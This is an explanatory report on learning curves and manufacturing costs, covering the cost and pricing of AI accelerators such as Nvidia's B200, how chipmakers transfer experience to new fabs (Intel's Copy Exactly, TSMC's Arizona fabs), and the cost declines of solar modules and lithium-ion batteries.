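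Buyers of AI processors care about computing performance, however, and the amount of computing that each transistor does can change. According to Nvidia's specifications, its A100 processor, from 2020, has 54 billion transistors and performs 312 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit matrix arithmetic that AI models use. Its H100, from 2022, has 80 billion transistors and performs about 989 trillion. For each billion transistors, the A100 therefore performs 5.8 trillion operations per second and the H100 performs 12.4 trillion. If the cost per transistor had risen by 50% between the two, the cost per operation would still have fallen by 30%.

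Chips made on newer nodes also use less electricity. TSMC advertises 25–30% lower power use for N2 than for its 3 nm process at the same speed, so a more expensive chip may still cost less to run.

These gains are also limited. Nvidia's B200, the H100's successor, performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second with 208 billion transistors. That is 10.8 trillion operations per second for each billion transistors, slightly fewer than the H100. Much of the B200's advertised advantage comes from arithmetic with 8 or 4 bits per number, which is faster but less precise. An AI model benefits only if it still works well at the lower precision, and designers cannot keep reducing the number of bits for long.

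Performance per dollar can keep improving while transistors get more expensive, but only through better designs, lower-precision arithmetic and lower power use. According to an article on the industry site Design & Reuse, manufacturing costs are now rising faster than increases in transistor density alone can offset.

### What an experience curve for computing should plot

For questions about AI, the best measure of chip cost is dollars per operation per second, at a stated numerical precision and with enough memory to keep the processor busy. The learning curve's horizontal axis should show the total computing capacity ever made, also in operations per second, rather than the number of chips or wafers.

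The choice of unit can change the measured learning rate. Suppose an industry makes a million chips of one design, then a million of a second design that is twice as fast and costs the same. If we count chips, cumulative production has doubled and the cost per chip has not changed, so the learning rate is zero. If we count computing capacity, cumulative production has tripled, which is 1.58 doublings, and the cost per operation has halved, so the learning rate is 35%.

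The vertical axis of a learning curve should show manufacturing cost wherever possible, because the selling price of an AI accelerator includes a large profit margin. Price is still the right measure of how much computing a budget buys today.

A curve drawn this way would combine yield, density and chip design, and only yield has a well-documented link to production. The learning rates of 20% for memory chips and 22% for wafers are therefore poor estimates of the rate for computing as a whole. They are more useful over a year or two, when the node and design are fixed and a factory can lower the cost of a chip mainly by increasing the share that work.

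## What does an AI accelerator cost to make, and why does it sell for more?

An AI accelerator is a processor built to train and run AI models, sold with its memory and packaging. Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to make and sells for roughly five times as much. Production experience can lower the manufacturing cost, but most published figures for the cost of computing use the selling price.

The B200 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nvidia began shipping the next generation, Vera Rubin, in August 2026. Vera Rubin generated $20 billion in the quarter that ended in October, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Nvidia's data-centre revenue that quarter was $107.6 billion, so older products still made up most of it.

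### The parts of a B200

The $6,400 figure comes from *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

| Item | Estimated cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Two logic chips | about $900 | $17,000 per wafer, yield of 40–70% |
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 | 192 gigabytes at $14–17 each |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | Nvidia's share of TSMC's packaging revenue |
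| Failed packages, circuit board, power parts, assembly and testing | about $1,500 | Packaging yield of 65–95% |
| Total | $6,400 | |

The logic chips do the arithmetic. About 64 chips of this size fit on a wafer, allowing for waste at its edge. At a yield of 60%, 38 of them work, so each working chip costs about $450. The last row is the total minus the other three rows.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed right beside the logic chips so that data reaches them quickly. Advanced packaging joins the logic chips and the memory stacks on one base with very fine wiring. TSMC calls its version CoWoS.

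The logic chips and memory in a package that fails its final test can't be recovered, so Epoch AI divides their cost by the packaging yield. The logic chips and memory in one B200 cost about $3,800. At a packaging yield of 80%, the cost of these parts per working B200 rises to $3,800 ÷ 0.8 = $4,750, an increase of $950. At a yield of 95%, the increase is only $200.

Better packaging is one of the more promising ways for production experience to make accelerators cheaper. Raising the packaging yield from 80% to 95% would save $750, or about 12% of the cost of making a B200. A 22% fall in wafer prices, matching the highest foundry learning rate that Goldberg and colleagues estimated, would save only about 4%.

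Few of the inputs are public, so Epoch AI gave each uncertain one a range and ran a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation repeatedly picks a random value from each range and adds up the cost. According to gentic.news, this produced a range of $5,700–7,300 for a B200. An analyst at the investment bank Raymond James had earlier estimated about $6,000 for a B200 and $3,100 for an H100, according to Tom's Hardware. The two B200 estimates are not fully independent, since Epoch AI also used analysts' figures for individual parts.

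The packaging figure is the least direct. Epoch AI estimated how much of TSMC's advanced packaging revenue came from Nvidia and divided that by 4.5–5 million Blackwell units. The result includes TSMC's profit on packaging, and the wafer and memory prices include their makers' profits too. The $6,400 is therefore what Nvidia pays its suppliers, which is more than the cost of the labour, materials and machines.

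### Selling price and gross margin

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that a Blackwell processor would sell for $30,000–40,000. He later said the price would vary because Nvidia sells whole systems, not just the chip. At those prices, a manufacturing cost of $6,400 is 16–21% of what the buyer pays. The remaining 79–84% is the gross margin, the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of the goods sold.

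Nvidia reported a somewhat lower gross margin for the whole company, 74.8% for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, compared with 73.4% a year earlier. Epoch AI says the company-wide figure is lower because most Blackwell revenue comes from larger assemblies, such as trays holding several processors, which probably have lower margins than the chip alone.

Prices for whole systems can't be compared with the cost of one chip. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* describes a planned data-centre site in Ohio where 1.5 million of its processors could bring in $150–200 billion, or $100,000–133,000 per processor. That money also pays for networking, ordinary processors and other equipment. Comparing the $6,400 cost of one chip with $100,000 would suggest a margin of 94%, which is much too high.

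### What the gap pays for

Design and software account for only a small part of the gap between what Nvidia's products cost and what customers pay for them. Most of the gap is profit. In the quarter to October 2026, the company had revenue of $115.8 billion, operating expenses of $9.2 billion and an operating profit of $77.5 billion. Out of every $100 that customers paid, about $25 covered the cost of the products, $8 covered research, software development, sales and administration, and $67 was operating profit.

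Research spending also looks small when calculated per chip, which avoids comparing it with this quarter's unusually high sales. Huang put Nvidia's spending on its modern processor designs at more than $10 billion. Spread over 4.5–5 million Blackwell units, $10 billion comes to $2,000–2,200 each. Adding this to the manufacturing cost gives about $8,500, still far below $30,000.

Most of the gap is therefore profit, which comes mainly from scarcity and market power. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Colette Kress told investors that customers' forecasts implied 100% growth in the next fiscal year, but that Nvidia could supply only about 70%. She expected supply to remain a bottleneck at least until the end of that fiscal year, in early 2028. When output can't rise, buyers who expect to earn a lot from computing bid against each other, and the price depends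 little on what a chip costs to make.

Nvidia would still have market power if supply caught up with demand. Many AI developers have written their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and moving them to another company's chips takes work. Nvidia also sells complete systems to governments and smaller firms that don't want to design their own. While the shortage lasts, it is hard to tell how much of the margin comes from the shortage and how much from market power. Customers want more chips than Nvidia can deliver at today's prices, which suggests that it could charge even more, so the first increases in supply may shorten the queue without lowering the price.

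### The memory shortage of 2026

Memory has become the largest component cost in AI accelerators, according to Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*, which covers chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon.

| Component | Share of cost, early 2024 | Share of cost, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% (48–56%) | 63% (60–67%) |
| Packaging | 19% (14–24%) | 15% (11–19%) |
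| Logic chips | 14% (12–17%) | 13% (10–16%) |
| Other parts | 15% (13–18%) | 10% (8–10%) |

The ranges show how each share changes if that component costs more or less than expected. Memory's share almost certainly rose, but the decline in packaging's share is less certain because its ranges overlap. Memory makes up a smaller share of the B200's cost, about 45%, partly because that estimate counts the memory in failed packages separately. Epoch AI also found that total spending on these components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and that memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

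In November 2025, Nvidia expected to keep its gross margin in the mid-70s despite rising costs (Fortune, 2025). By August 2026 memory prices had risen more than the company had foreseen, and Kress expected them to rise further in 2027. She told investors that the margin would fall to 71–72% around the end of 2026, then settle at 72–73% once price increases took effect. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that Nvidia repeated the 71–72% forecast in November 2026 and that its commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity had grown from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months. Those commitments had been $119 billion in the spring, and most of the increase from there to $279 billion was for memory.

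Prices for Nvidia AI systems shipped from early 2027, including those with Vera Rubin and Blackwell processors, will rise by more than 15%, according to Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026). Stanciuc's *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (2026) attributes the increases to memory prices.

A rough calculation suggests that Nvidia is raising its prices by more than its costs have risen. Suppose a system sells for $100 and costs $25 to make, a margin of 75%. If the price rises to $115 and the margin settles at 72.5%, the new cost is 27.5% of $115, or about $32. The price has then risen by $15 and the cost by about $7, so profit per system grows from $75 to about $83 even though the percentage margin falls. The true figures will differ, because this calculation assumes the product stays the same and Nvidia's sales are shifting to Vera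 Rubin.

Memory makers are also earning more. Micron, one of the three companies that make HBM, reported a record gross margin in mid-2026 and expected supply to stay tight beyond 2027. S&P Global (2026) adds that Micron's customers had signed agreements guaranteeing it at least $100 billion in revenue, backed by about $18 billion in cash deposits. If HBM prices doubled, the cost of making a B200 at a packaging yield of 80% would rise by about $3,600, or more than half, even if no factory became less efficient.

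Packaging shortages, by contrast, raise prices mainly by limiting how many accelerators Nvidia can sell, because packaging is a fairly small part of the cost. When packaging limited the supply of H100s, resellers charged $30,000–40,000 for a chip that cost about $3,100 to make. According to Epoch AI, advanced packaging was the main limit on accelerator production in late 2024, and memory became the main limit in 2025. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes logic wafers, packaging and HBM as all in tight supply since 2023, with TSMC controlling nearly all of the packaging.

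Microsoft planned $190 billion of capital spending for one fiscal year, including about $25 billion to cover higher component prices. At the earlier prices, the same purchases would have cost about $165 billion.

### Why a curve fitted to prices can mislead

The following numbers are illustrative. An accelerator costs $6,400 to make and sells for $32,000, so manufacturing is 20% of the price.

| What changes | Manufacturing cost | Gross margin | Price | Change in price |
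|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $6,400 | 80% | $32,000 | – |
| Cost falls 20%, seller keeps the saving | $5,120 | 84% | $32,000 | 0% |
| Cost falls 20%, seller passes on the saving in full | $5,120 | 83% | $30,720 | −4% |
| Cost falls 20%, margin stays at 80% | $5,120 | 80% | $25,600 | −20% |
| Cost stays the same, margin falls to 50% | $6,400 | 50% | $12,800 | −60% |

At a 20% learning rate, one doubling of cumulative production could lower the price by 20%, by 4% or not at all, depending on how the seller sets it. During a shortage, the seller has little reason to pass on any savings. Stronger competition could cut the price by more than half even if the chip became no cheaper to make.

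Changes in margin can badly distort a learning rate measured from prices. Suppose cumulative production doubles twice and the manufacturing cost falls by 20% each time, from $6,400 to $4,096. If the gross margin falls from 80% to 50% over the same period, the price drops from $32,000 to $8,192. An analyst who sees only prices would calculate a learning rate of 49%. Extending that curve for two more doublings gives a price of about $2,100, below the manufacturing cost of about $2,600, because the curve includes a fall in margin that can happen only once.

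The error can also go the other way. If the margin rose from 50% to 80% during those two doublings, the price would rise from $12,800 to $20,480, and the learning rate would appear negative.

Epoch AI estimates that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. That figure is a poor measure of learning in production, because it also reflects better chip designs and any change in margins.

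### Companies that make chips for their own use

A company that designs its own accelerator doesn't pay Nvidia's margin. Google designs its TPUs with the chip company Broadcom, and Amazon's own design group develops its Trainium chips with help from firms such as Marvell and Alchip, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. These companies still pay TSMC's and the memory makers' prices, their design partner's fee, and the full cost of developing a chip and its software.

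Suppose such a chip costs its owner $12,800, twice the manufacturing cost in the table above, and developing it costs another $2 billion. With $32 billion, a company could get 2.3 million of its own chips or buy 1 million from Nvidia at $32,000 each. With $2.5 billion, it could get about 39,000 of its own or 78,000 from Nvidia. The two options cost the same at around 104,000 chips, so only very large buyers save money by making their own. Even for them, the advantage shrinks if their chip is slower. Huang argues that many custom chips can only run finished models for one company's service, while Nvidia's can do any AI work and run in any cloud.

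Chips are also only part of the cost of computing. Huang put the price of a one-gigawatt data centre at about $60 billion, including about $40 billion for Nvidia. At a gross margin of 75%, Nvidia's part costs about $10 billion to make. A company that could get equivalent equipment at a 50% margin would pay $20 billion for it, and $40 billion for the whole data centre. Halving the price of the equipment would therefore let the same budget buy only 50% more computing.

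Dividing an AI company's chip spending by Nvidia's prices can therefore underestimate its number of chips by half or more if the company makes its own. The error is smaller for spending on whole data centres.

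## Can a new factory start where the old one left off?

A rapid expansion of chip or robot production would require many new factories. When analysts apply Wright's law to a whole industry, they add up the units from every factory. That makes sense only if a new factory can use the experience gained at the old ones. If that experience stays in the plant where it was gained, each new factory starts with costs near the top of the curve.

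### What a new site inherits

Suppose a factory has made a million units, its unit cost has fallen to $100, and its learning rate is 20%. A second factory starts with some share of that experience and adds to it with its own output.

| Experience inherited | Cost of first unit | Unit 10,000 | Unit 100,000 | Unit 1,000,000 | Average of the first million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100 | $100 | $97 | $80 | $88 |
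| 50% | $125 | $124 | $118 | $88 | $102 |
| None | $8,542 | $440 | $210 | $100 | $147 |

A new factory that inherits half of the old one's experience is only one doubling behind. Its unit cost starts 25% above the old factory's, and its first million units cost 15% more on average than they would with full inheritance. With no inheritance, the first unit costs 85 times as much as a unit from the old factory, and the first million cost 67% more on average than with full inheritance.

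At least one new chip process has started about as badly as that last number implies. Appleyard and colleagues compared the yields of eight processes for making 4-megabit memory chips, assuming the same cost per wafer. A chip cost about $15 before yield losses. One process began with so few working chips that each one cost up to $1,466 more than the best producer's.

Costs also depend on whether factories keep sharing what they learn after they open. Suppose ten new sites each inherit all the earlier experience and make 100,000 units. If they pool what they learn, total experience doubles to two million units and the cost falls to $80 at every site. If each learns only from its own output, its experience grows by a tenth and its cost falls only to $97.

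### Plants, firms and industries

In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple looked for such sharing among the American yards that built Liberty ships. Yards that opened late were more productive at first than the early yards had been. Once open, however, they did not seem to benefit from what other yards learned later, which resembles the $97 case. Better equipment may explain part of the late yards' good start, since Thompson found that capital investment mattered a great deal for these ships.

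Argote, Epple and Eric Darr later studied 36 pizza shops belonging to ten franchise owners. A shop's costs fell as other shops with the same owner gained experience, but not as shops with other owners did. Knowledge spreads between firms more easily in chipmaking. Irwin and Klenow found that a firm learned about a third as much from each chip a rival made as from each chip it made itself, and Goldberg and colleagues found that learning also crossed borders.

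Hatch and Mowery conclude in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* that part of what engineers learn while developing a chipmaking process applies only where they developed it. A company effectively loses that knowledge when it moves the process to a production fab, even one of its own. Companies introduced new processes more successfully if they had a dedicated development fab, put it close to the production fab and used the same equipment in both.

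If a new fab's yield is 20% below its parent's, each working chip costs 25% more, the same increase the table shows for inheriting half the experience. According to Appleyard and colleagues, fabs that began with very high defect densities had great difficulty catching up, especially on the most advanced processes. Some cost differences between the eight memory processes remained after three years.

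Salomon and Martin (2008), in *Learning, Knowledge Transfer, and Technology Implementation Performance*, studied how long memory-chip makers took to build new plants and get them running. This took less time when the firm and the industry had more experience, and more time when the plant was abroad or used the most advanced technology.

The experience probably has to be recent. Cabral and Leiblein (2001), in *Adoption of a Process Innovation with Learning‐by‐Doing*, found that chip makers with production experience of the previous generation were more likely to adopt a new process. They found no evidence that experience with older generations, or knowledge held by others in the region, made a difference. The study covers adoption rather than cost, but it suggests that a company can't rely on its production experience from ten years ago to open an advanced fab.

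### Copy Exactly

Intel addressed the transfer problem by making its factories identical. In the 1980s, it had let each factory adapt its 1-micron process. Two of the factories already made other products, so their engineers changed equipment and settings to suit their existing lines. Each factory repeated much of the same learning curve. Gasser (1998), in *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, blames uncontrolled engineering changes for limiting Intel's output in that generation.

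Intel introduced a method called Copy Exactly around 1991, and its factories came to share the same equipment, recipes, and even paint and floor tiles. In STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), the transcript of a talk at Stanford, an Intel executive recalls telling the 21 other people at a meeting about the method that they could vote, but that his vote would outweigh all of theirs combined.

The method works roughly as follows:

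1. The production fab buys the same machines as the development fab and installs them in the same way, down to the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them.
2. Engineers match the physical inputs to each machine, such as gas flows, temperatures and pressures.
3. They compare the result of each process step, for example the thickness of a film.
4. They compare small test circuits, and then finished chips.
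5. If any result differs, they look for the cause. They may not adjust another setting to compensate, because that could upset something nobody measures.
6. Once the fabs match, any improvement goes into all of them together, under the control of a joint committee.

The last step matters most for a company that runs many sites, because it keeps them learning from one another, as in the $80 case above. Without it, ten teams might each solve the same problem.

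This fussiness makes sense because a chip passes through hundreds of operations and one bad operation can ruin it. If there are 500 operations and each spoils an extra 0.1% of the chips in the new fab, yield falls to 0.999^500, or 61%, of the old fab's. Some of the causes are obscure. Air pressure and the temperature of the rinsing water can affect yield, and at Intel the length of a cooling hose once had a catastrophic effect.

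Copying also makes faults easier to find. When Intel moved its 0.5-micron process, a subtle problem appeared in the chips' metal wiring. Because almost everything else was the same, engineers had only two possible causes to check, and within a week they traced the problem to a typing error in a recipe.

The two new factories for that process matched the parent's yields, and all three then improved together. *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2004) contrasts this with the 1-micron generation, when yields dropped after the transfer. The comparison covers only Intel, which changed more than its copying rules between the two generations. But Hatch and Mowery's finding about identical equipment comes from many companies and also suggests that copying helps.

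Terwiesch and Xu also explain when copying is worthwhile. In their model, engineers' knowledge of a process grows with the effort they put into learning and shrinks whenever they change the process, so it can be better to postpone a change even if the change itself is free. This is most likely when engineers understand the process poorly at first, demand is rising steeply and the product will soon be obsolete.

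An AI boom would meet most of those conditions. The drawback of copying an old factory is that the new one opens with machines that are already a few years old. One supplier's marketing director complained that Intel used "some of the oldest equipment in the business", and most of Intel's competitors preferred to change more as they ramped up production.

### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC's fabs in Arizona are the most prominent current attempt to move advanced chipmaking to another country. TSMC announced the project in 2020. In 2023 it postponed production because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, and it brought in technicians from Taiwan. The first fab began high-volume production in the last quarter of 2024, according to company remarks posted on SemiWiki.

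Estimates of the extra cost of making chips in the United States rather than Taiwan have fallen a lot, though they measure different things. In 2022 TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, put it at about 50%, based on an older TSMC plant in the Pacific Northwest. In early 2023 its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said that construction cost four to five times as much. In 2025 Dan Hutcheson, of the research firm TechInsights, estimated that processing a wafer in Arizona cost less than 10% more. That same year Lisa Su, the chief executive of the chip designer AMD, said her company would pay 5–20% more for chips made there.

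The yield seems to have transferred almost completely. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that Rick Cassidy, who headed TSMC's American business, had said Arizona's yield was about four percentage points above that of comparable plants in Taiwan. His figure described early production and came without published data. The process was also mature, and TSMC had already solved its main problems in Taiwan. Arizona is therefore good evidence that a company can move a well-understood process abroad, but much weaker evidence that it could start its newest process there.

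TSMC still starts its newest processes in Taiwan. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the first Arizona fab was contributing to profits. The second will make 3 nm chips from the third quarter of 2027, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), an account of TSMC's October 2026 earnings call. By then Taiwan will have been making 3 nm chips for more than four years.

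TSMC's margins give a rough, ongoing measure of what its foreign fabs cost. In 2025, the company lowered its estimate of the fabs' effect on that year's gross margin from a reduction of 2–3 percentage points to one of 1–2, because of its larger scale (*Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2025). In July 2026, it forecast a reduction of 2–3 points in the first few years of the overseas expansion and 3–4 points later (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). 张 records that in October Huang put the figure for 2026 at nearly 2 points and repeated the forecast of 3–4 for later years. Huang acknowledged that costs abroad were still higher.

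The reduction in gross margin can grow from 2 points to 4 without the foreign fabs getting worse, because they will also make up more of the company's sales. Suppose TSMC would have a gross margin of 68% without them and charges the same prices everywhere. Chips that sell for $100 would then cost $32 to make in Taiwan. The revenue shares below are illustrative.

| Foreign fabs' share of revenue | Reduction in TSMC's margin | Foreign fabs' own margin | Their cost per $100 of sales |
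|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 points | 28% | $72 |
| 10% | 2 points | 48% | $52 |
| 20% | 2 points | 58% | $42 |
| 20% | 4 points | 48% | $52 |

If the share rose from 5% to 20% while the reduction doubled, the foreign fabs' cost per $100 of sales would fall from $72 to $52. All these costs exceed Taiwan's $32 by much more than Hutcheson's 10%, probably partly because TSMC has to pay for all of a fab's machines even when the fab is only partly filled. The foreign figures also include TSMC's plants in Japan and Germany, which make older kinds of chip.

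TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October that wafer prices depend partly on where the company makes the wafers, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價* (2026). If customers pay extra for American wafers, the cost gap is wider than the margins suggest.

TSMC expected the start of 2 nm production in Taiwan to take 3–4 percentage points off its margin in the second half of 2026. So a new process currently reduces the company's margin more than all its new foreign sites do.

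### Costs that end and costs that stay

Construction is a large one-off cost. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* cites figures from Exyte, a fab builder, that put construction time at about 38 months in the United States and 19 in Taiwan. Building takes longer in the United States because permits are slower and crews don't work around the clock. Training, visiting experts and low early yields add to the cost of starting up.

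Higher wages raise a factory's costs for as long as the wage gap lasts, but not by much. Hutcheson put labour at under 2% of the cost of a wafer, so tripling wages would add less than 4%. Most of the cost is equipment, whose price is roughly the same everywhere.

Scale and suppliers fall somewhere in between. A small site spreads its fixed costs over fewer wafers, and chemical and parts suppliers have little reason to move near it. In a study of American chip subsidies for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, Wu and Liu describe a size that a site must reach before suppliers relocate. TSMC may be large enough to reach it. Its plans for Arizona have grown to $265 billion, for 12 fabs and a research centre, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC weighs margin hit against long-term AI payoff in US push*. The research centre could also reduce the disadvantage of being far from the engineers who develop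 new processes.

Each factory bears its start-up costs only once, but they stay in the industry's average cost as long as it keeps building new factories fast enough. Suppose a fab's output costs 50% more in its first year only. If the number of fabs grows by 10% a year, about one in eleven is new, and the average cost is about 5% higher. If the number doubles every year, half are new and the average is 25% higher, which exactly cancels the saving from one doubling of cumulative output at a 20% learning rate. The industry loses that saving only once, because the average stays 25% higher while the number of fabs keeps doubling, and learning continues to lower the underlying cost.

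### What people, documents and machines can carry

Appleyard and colleagues followed two chip companies, under the pseudonyms Multiplex and Supreme, as each moved a new process into production. Multiplex developed its process in a fab that could also produce in volume, so its engineers met the problems of mass production before the transfer. Staff from the receiving fab worked there for six months to a year and took home a thick binder of specifications, including a section on patterns of failure to help with later faults. A transfer team of 20 to 30 people managed the move, and the original line ran for at least another year as a reference.

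Supreme sent fewer people, for shorter visits. Within six months of the transfer, it switched to a different receiving fab that used another wafer size. The project ran about a year late. Poor transfer was only part of the reason, since about 90% of the project's process steps were new, compared with 50–55% in a typical new process.

Staff can pass on more than documents, which contain only what someone has noticed and written down. For example, staff may know how a machine behaves shortly before it fails. In a laboratory experiment, *Tacit knowledge transfer and spillover learning in ramp-ups* (2019) found that learning from one production start carried over to the next. It also examined how people pass on unwritten knowledge by watching and imitating one another.

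Automation can let a new fab load the old one's settings on its first day and compare thousands of measurements between the two. But a system that records temperatures and pressures would have missed the length of Intel's cooling hose unless someone had thought to record it. In the car plant that Levitt and colleagues studied, the second shift started near the first shift's level partly because it took over the same machines, including fixes that a new plant has to make again.

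A company cannot transfer one site's physical conditions to another. Even Multiplex, which spent about six years making its factories match, had to allow different settings for altitude and temperature. A new fab's local suppliers, water and power also need work that documentation from another factory cannot replace.

Software and documents cost almost nothing to copy, so a fast expansion would probably run short of experienced people first. If the number of fabs doubled every year, each existing fab would have to train the staff of one new fab a year while running its own lines. The engineers doing the training would have less time to raise yields at their own fabs.

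## How far have solar panels and batteries fallen in cost?

Solar panels now cost less than 0.5% as much per watt as they did in 1976. The price of lithium-ion battery cells has fallen by about 97% since they went on sale in 1991. Both prices have fallen by roughly 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. Neither price has fallen steadily, because shortages of silicon and lithium temporarily raised prices and Chinese overcapacity later depressed them.

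### The long records

| Product and measure | Years | Start | End | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules, price per watt | 1976–2019 | $106.09 | $0.38 | 99.6% |
| Solar modules, manufacturing cost per watt | 1980–2012 | $29.07 | $1.08 | 96% |
| Battery packs, price per kWh | 2010–2025 | $1,474 | $108 | 93% |

All these figures are adjusted for inflation. The solar prices come from Our World in Data, and the manufacturing costs come from *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018). The battery pack prices come from the research firm BloombergNEF, whose head of clean transport, McKerracher, summarised the series. A pack contains many cells, plus casing and electronics.

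Between 1976 and the end of 2024, cumulative solar capacity doubled more than 22 times, to about 1.9 million megawatts. *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline* (Ziegler and Trancik, 2021) combined 90 data series on battery prices, sales, patents and performance. Annual sales of lithium-ion cells, measured by storage capacity, grew about 50,000-fold between 1992 and the late 2010s.

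Lithium-ion batteries became cheaper so quickly mainly because production grew rapidly. Their learning rate is ordinary. Ziegler and Trancik found a rate of 20.4% for cells of all shapes, compared with averages of 17% for energy technologies and 28% for chemical production. But cell prices fell by 13.1% a year, against an average of 7.6% across many other industries. At a 20.4% learning rate, that decline requires cumulative production to double about every 1.6 years.

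### How the learning rate depends on the measurement

Earlier studies of lithium-ion cells reported learning rates from 14% to 30%, and the price data behind them differed widely. In a 2020 preprint, Ziegler and Trancik showed that, depending on the data used, simple extrapolations put the year when prices would reach $75 per kWh anywhere from 2009 to 2027, and $20 per kWh anywhere from 2015 to 2042.

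Much of the spread in published learning rates comes from the choice of years. Ziegler and Trancik used one price series and one sales series to calculate a learning rate for every period of seven or more years between 1991 and 2016. These rates, together with those calculated the same way for cylindrical cells, covered nearly the whole range of published rates. Longer periods gave more consistent rates, and the average rate did not clearly rise or fall over time.

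The units on each axis matter too.

| Price measured | Experience measured | Learning rate, 1992–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| All cells, per kWh | Energy capacity sold | 18.9% |
| All cells, per kWh | Number of cells sold | 20.4% |
| Cylindrical cells, per kWh | Number of cylindrical cells sold | 24.0% |
| All cells, per kWh and energy density | Number of cells sold | 26.6% |
| Cylindrical cells, per kWh and energy density | Number of cylindrical cells sold | 30.9% |

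Cylindrical cells have a higher learning rate than cells in general even though their prices fell at almost the same speed, about 13% a year. Their sales grew more slowly, so the same fall in price took place over fewer doublings.

The last two rows include improvements in performance. Energy density, the energy that fits in a litre of battery, rose from about 200 to over 700 watt-hours per litre. Ziegler and Trancik divided the price per kWh by energy density, so doubling the density counts as much as halving the price. That may be reasonable for phones, but compactness has little value in grid storage, so the lower rates are more relevant there. However, Ziegler and Trancik suggest that batteries designed without tight limits on size and weight might get cheaper faster than past cells did.

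Price and cost can also give different learning rates. In the late 1990s, a cylindrical cell sold for an average of $2,140 per kWh, while Ziegler, Song and Trancik (2021) estimated in *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* that it cost $810 per kWh to make. By the early 2010s, the price was $260 and the cost $210. If the cost fell by 20% per doubling of cumulative production over that period, the price fell by 29%. The gap in the 1990s is uncertain because most of the cost data come from nearer 2000, when the price had already fallen to $990. Measured from $990, the price fell by 74%, the same as the cost.

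The learning rate for battery packs also depends on whether we count the cells that went into phones and laptops. Manufacturers had made more than 100 gigawatt-hours of lithium-ion cells by 2010 and probably less than 10,000 by 2025. This increase of at most a hundredfold implies that pack prices fell by about a third or more with each doubling of cumulative production. If we count only packs for electric vehicles, of which there were very few in 2010, production doubled many more times and the learning rate is much lower.

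### What made them cheaper

Kavlak and colleagues wrote an equation that calculates the cost of a solar module from things engineers can measure, such as the thickness of the silicon and the size of the factory. They then worked out how much each contributed to the fall in cost. The savings overlap, so adding up what each change would save alone would overstate the total. Suppose a module uses $4 of silicon, and both the amount of silicon and its price per kilogram halve. Either change alone would save $2, but together they save $3, so the method attributes $1.50 to each change.

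In general, if part of the cost falls from C₁ to C₂, and one of the factors multiplied together in it falls from r₁ to r₂, the saving credited to that factor is

(C₁ − C₂) / ln(C₁/C₂) × ln(r₁/r₂)

| Change | 1980 | 2012 | Share of fall, 1980–2001 | Share of fall, 2001–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module efficiency | 8% | 15.2% | 24% | 12% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | – | – | 22% | 14% |
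| Silicon price per kg | $126 | $26 | 18% | 3% |
| Silicon thickness, including waste | 2.5 mm | 0.4 mm | 15% | 8% |
| Wafer area | 90 cm² | 243 cm² | 11% | 16% |
| Factory output per year | 1 MW | 1,000 MW | 8% | 36% |
| Yield | 75% | 95% | 7% | 7% |
| Other factory costs | – | – | −5% | 4% |

Efficiency is the share of sunlight that a module turns into electricity. Raising it lowers every other cost per watt, because the same glass, silicon and labour produce more power.

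Kavlak and colleagues then assigned each change to a broader cause, and Ziegler and colleagues did the same for cylindrical battery cells.

| Cause | Solar modules, 1980–2012 | Battery cells, late 1990s to early 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Public and private research | 59% | 54% |
| Economies of scale | 22% | 30% |
| Learning by doing | 7% | 2% |
| Other | 12% | 14% |

Fitting more charge into a cell of the same size accounted for 38% of the fall in battery costs, more than any other change. The standard cell that Ziegler and colleagues studied held 1.7 ampere-hours in the late 1990s and 3.1 in the early 2010s. Cheaper materials for the cathode, the positive electrode, contributed 18%, and lower non-material costs, such as labour and equipment, contributed 14%. About half of the total decline came from chemistry and materials science.

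The shares for learning by doing are small partly because both studies define it narrowly. They count only gradual improvements from routine production, mostly better yield, and classify anything that needed a laboratory or a pilot line as research. Classifying the improvements takes judgement, but research remained the largest contributor for batteries under nearly all the alternatives that Ziegler and colleagues tried. In an earlier study of solar modules, Gregory Nemet attributed 46% of the cost decline over a similar period before 2001 to factory size, compared with Kavlak and colleagues' 8%.

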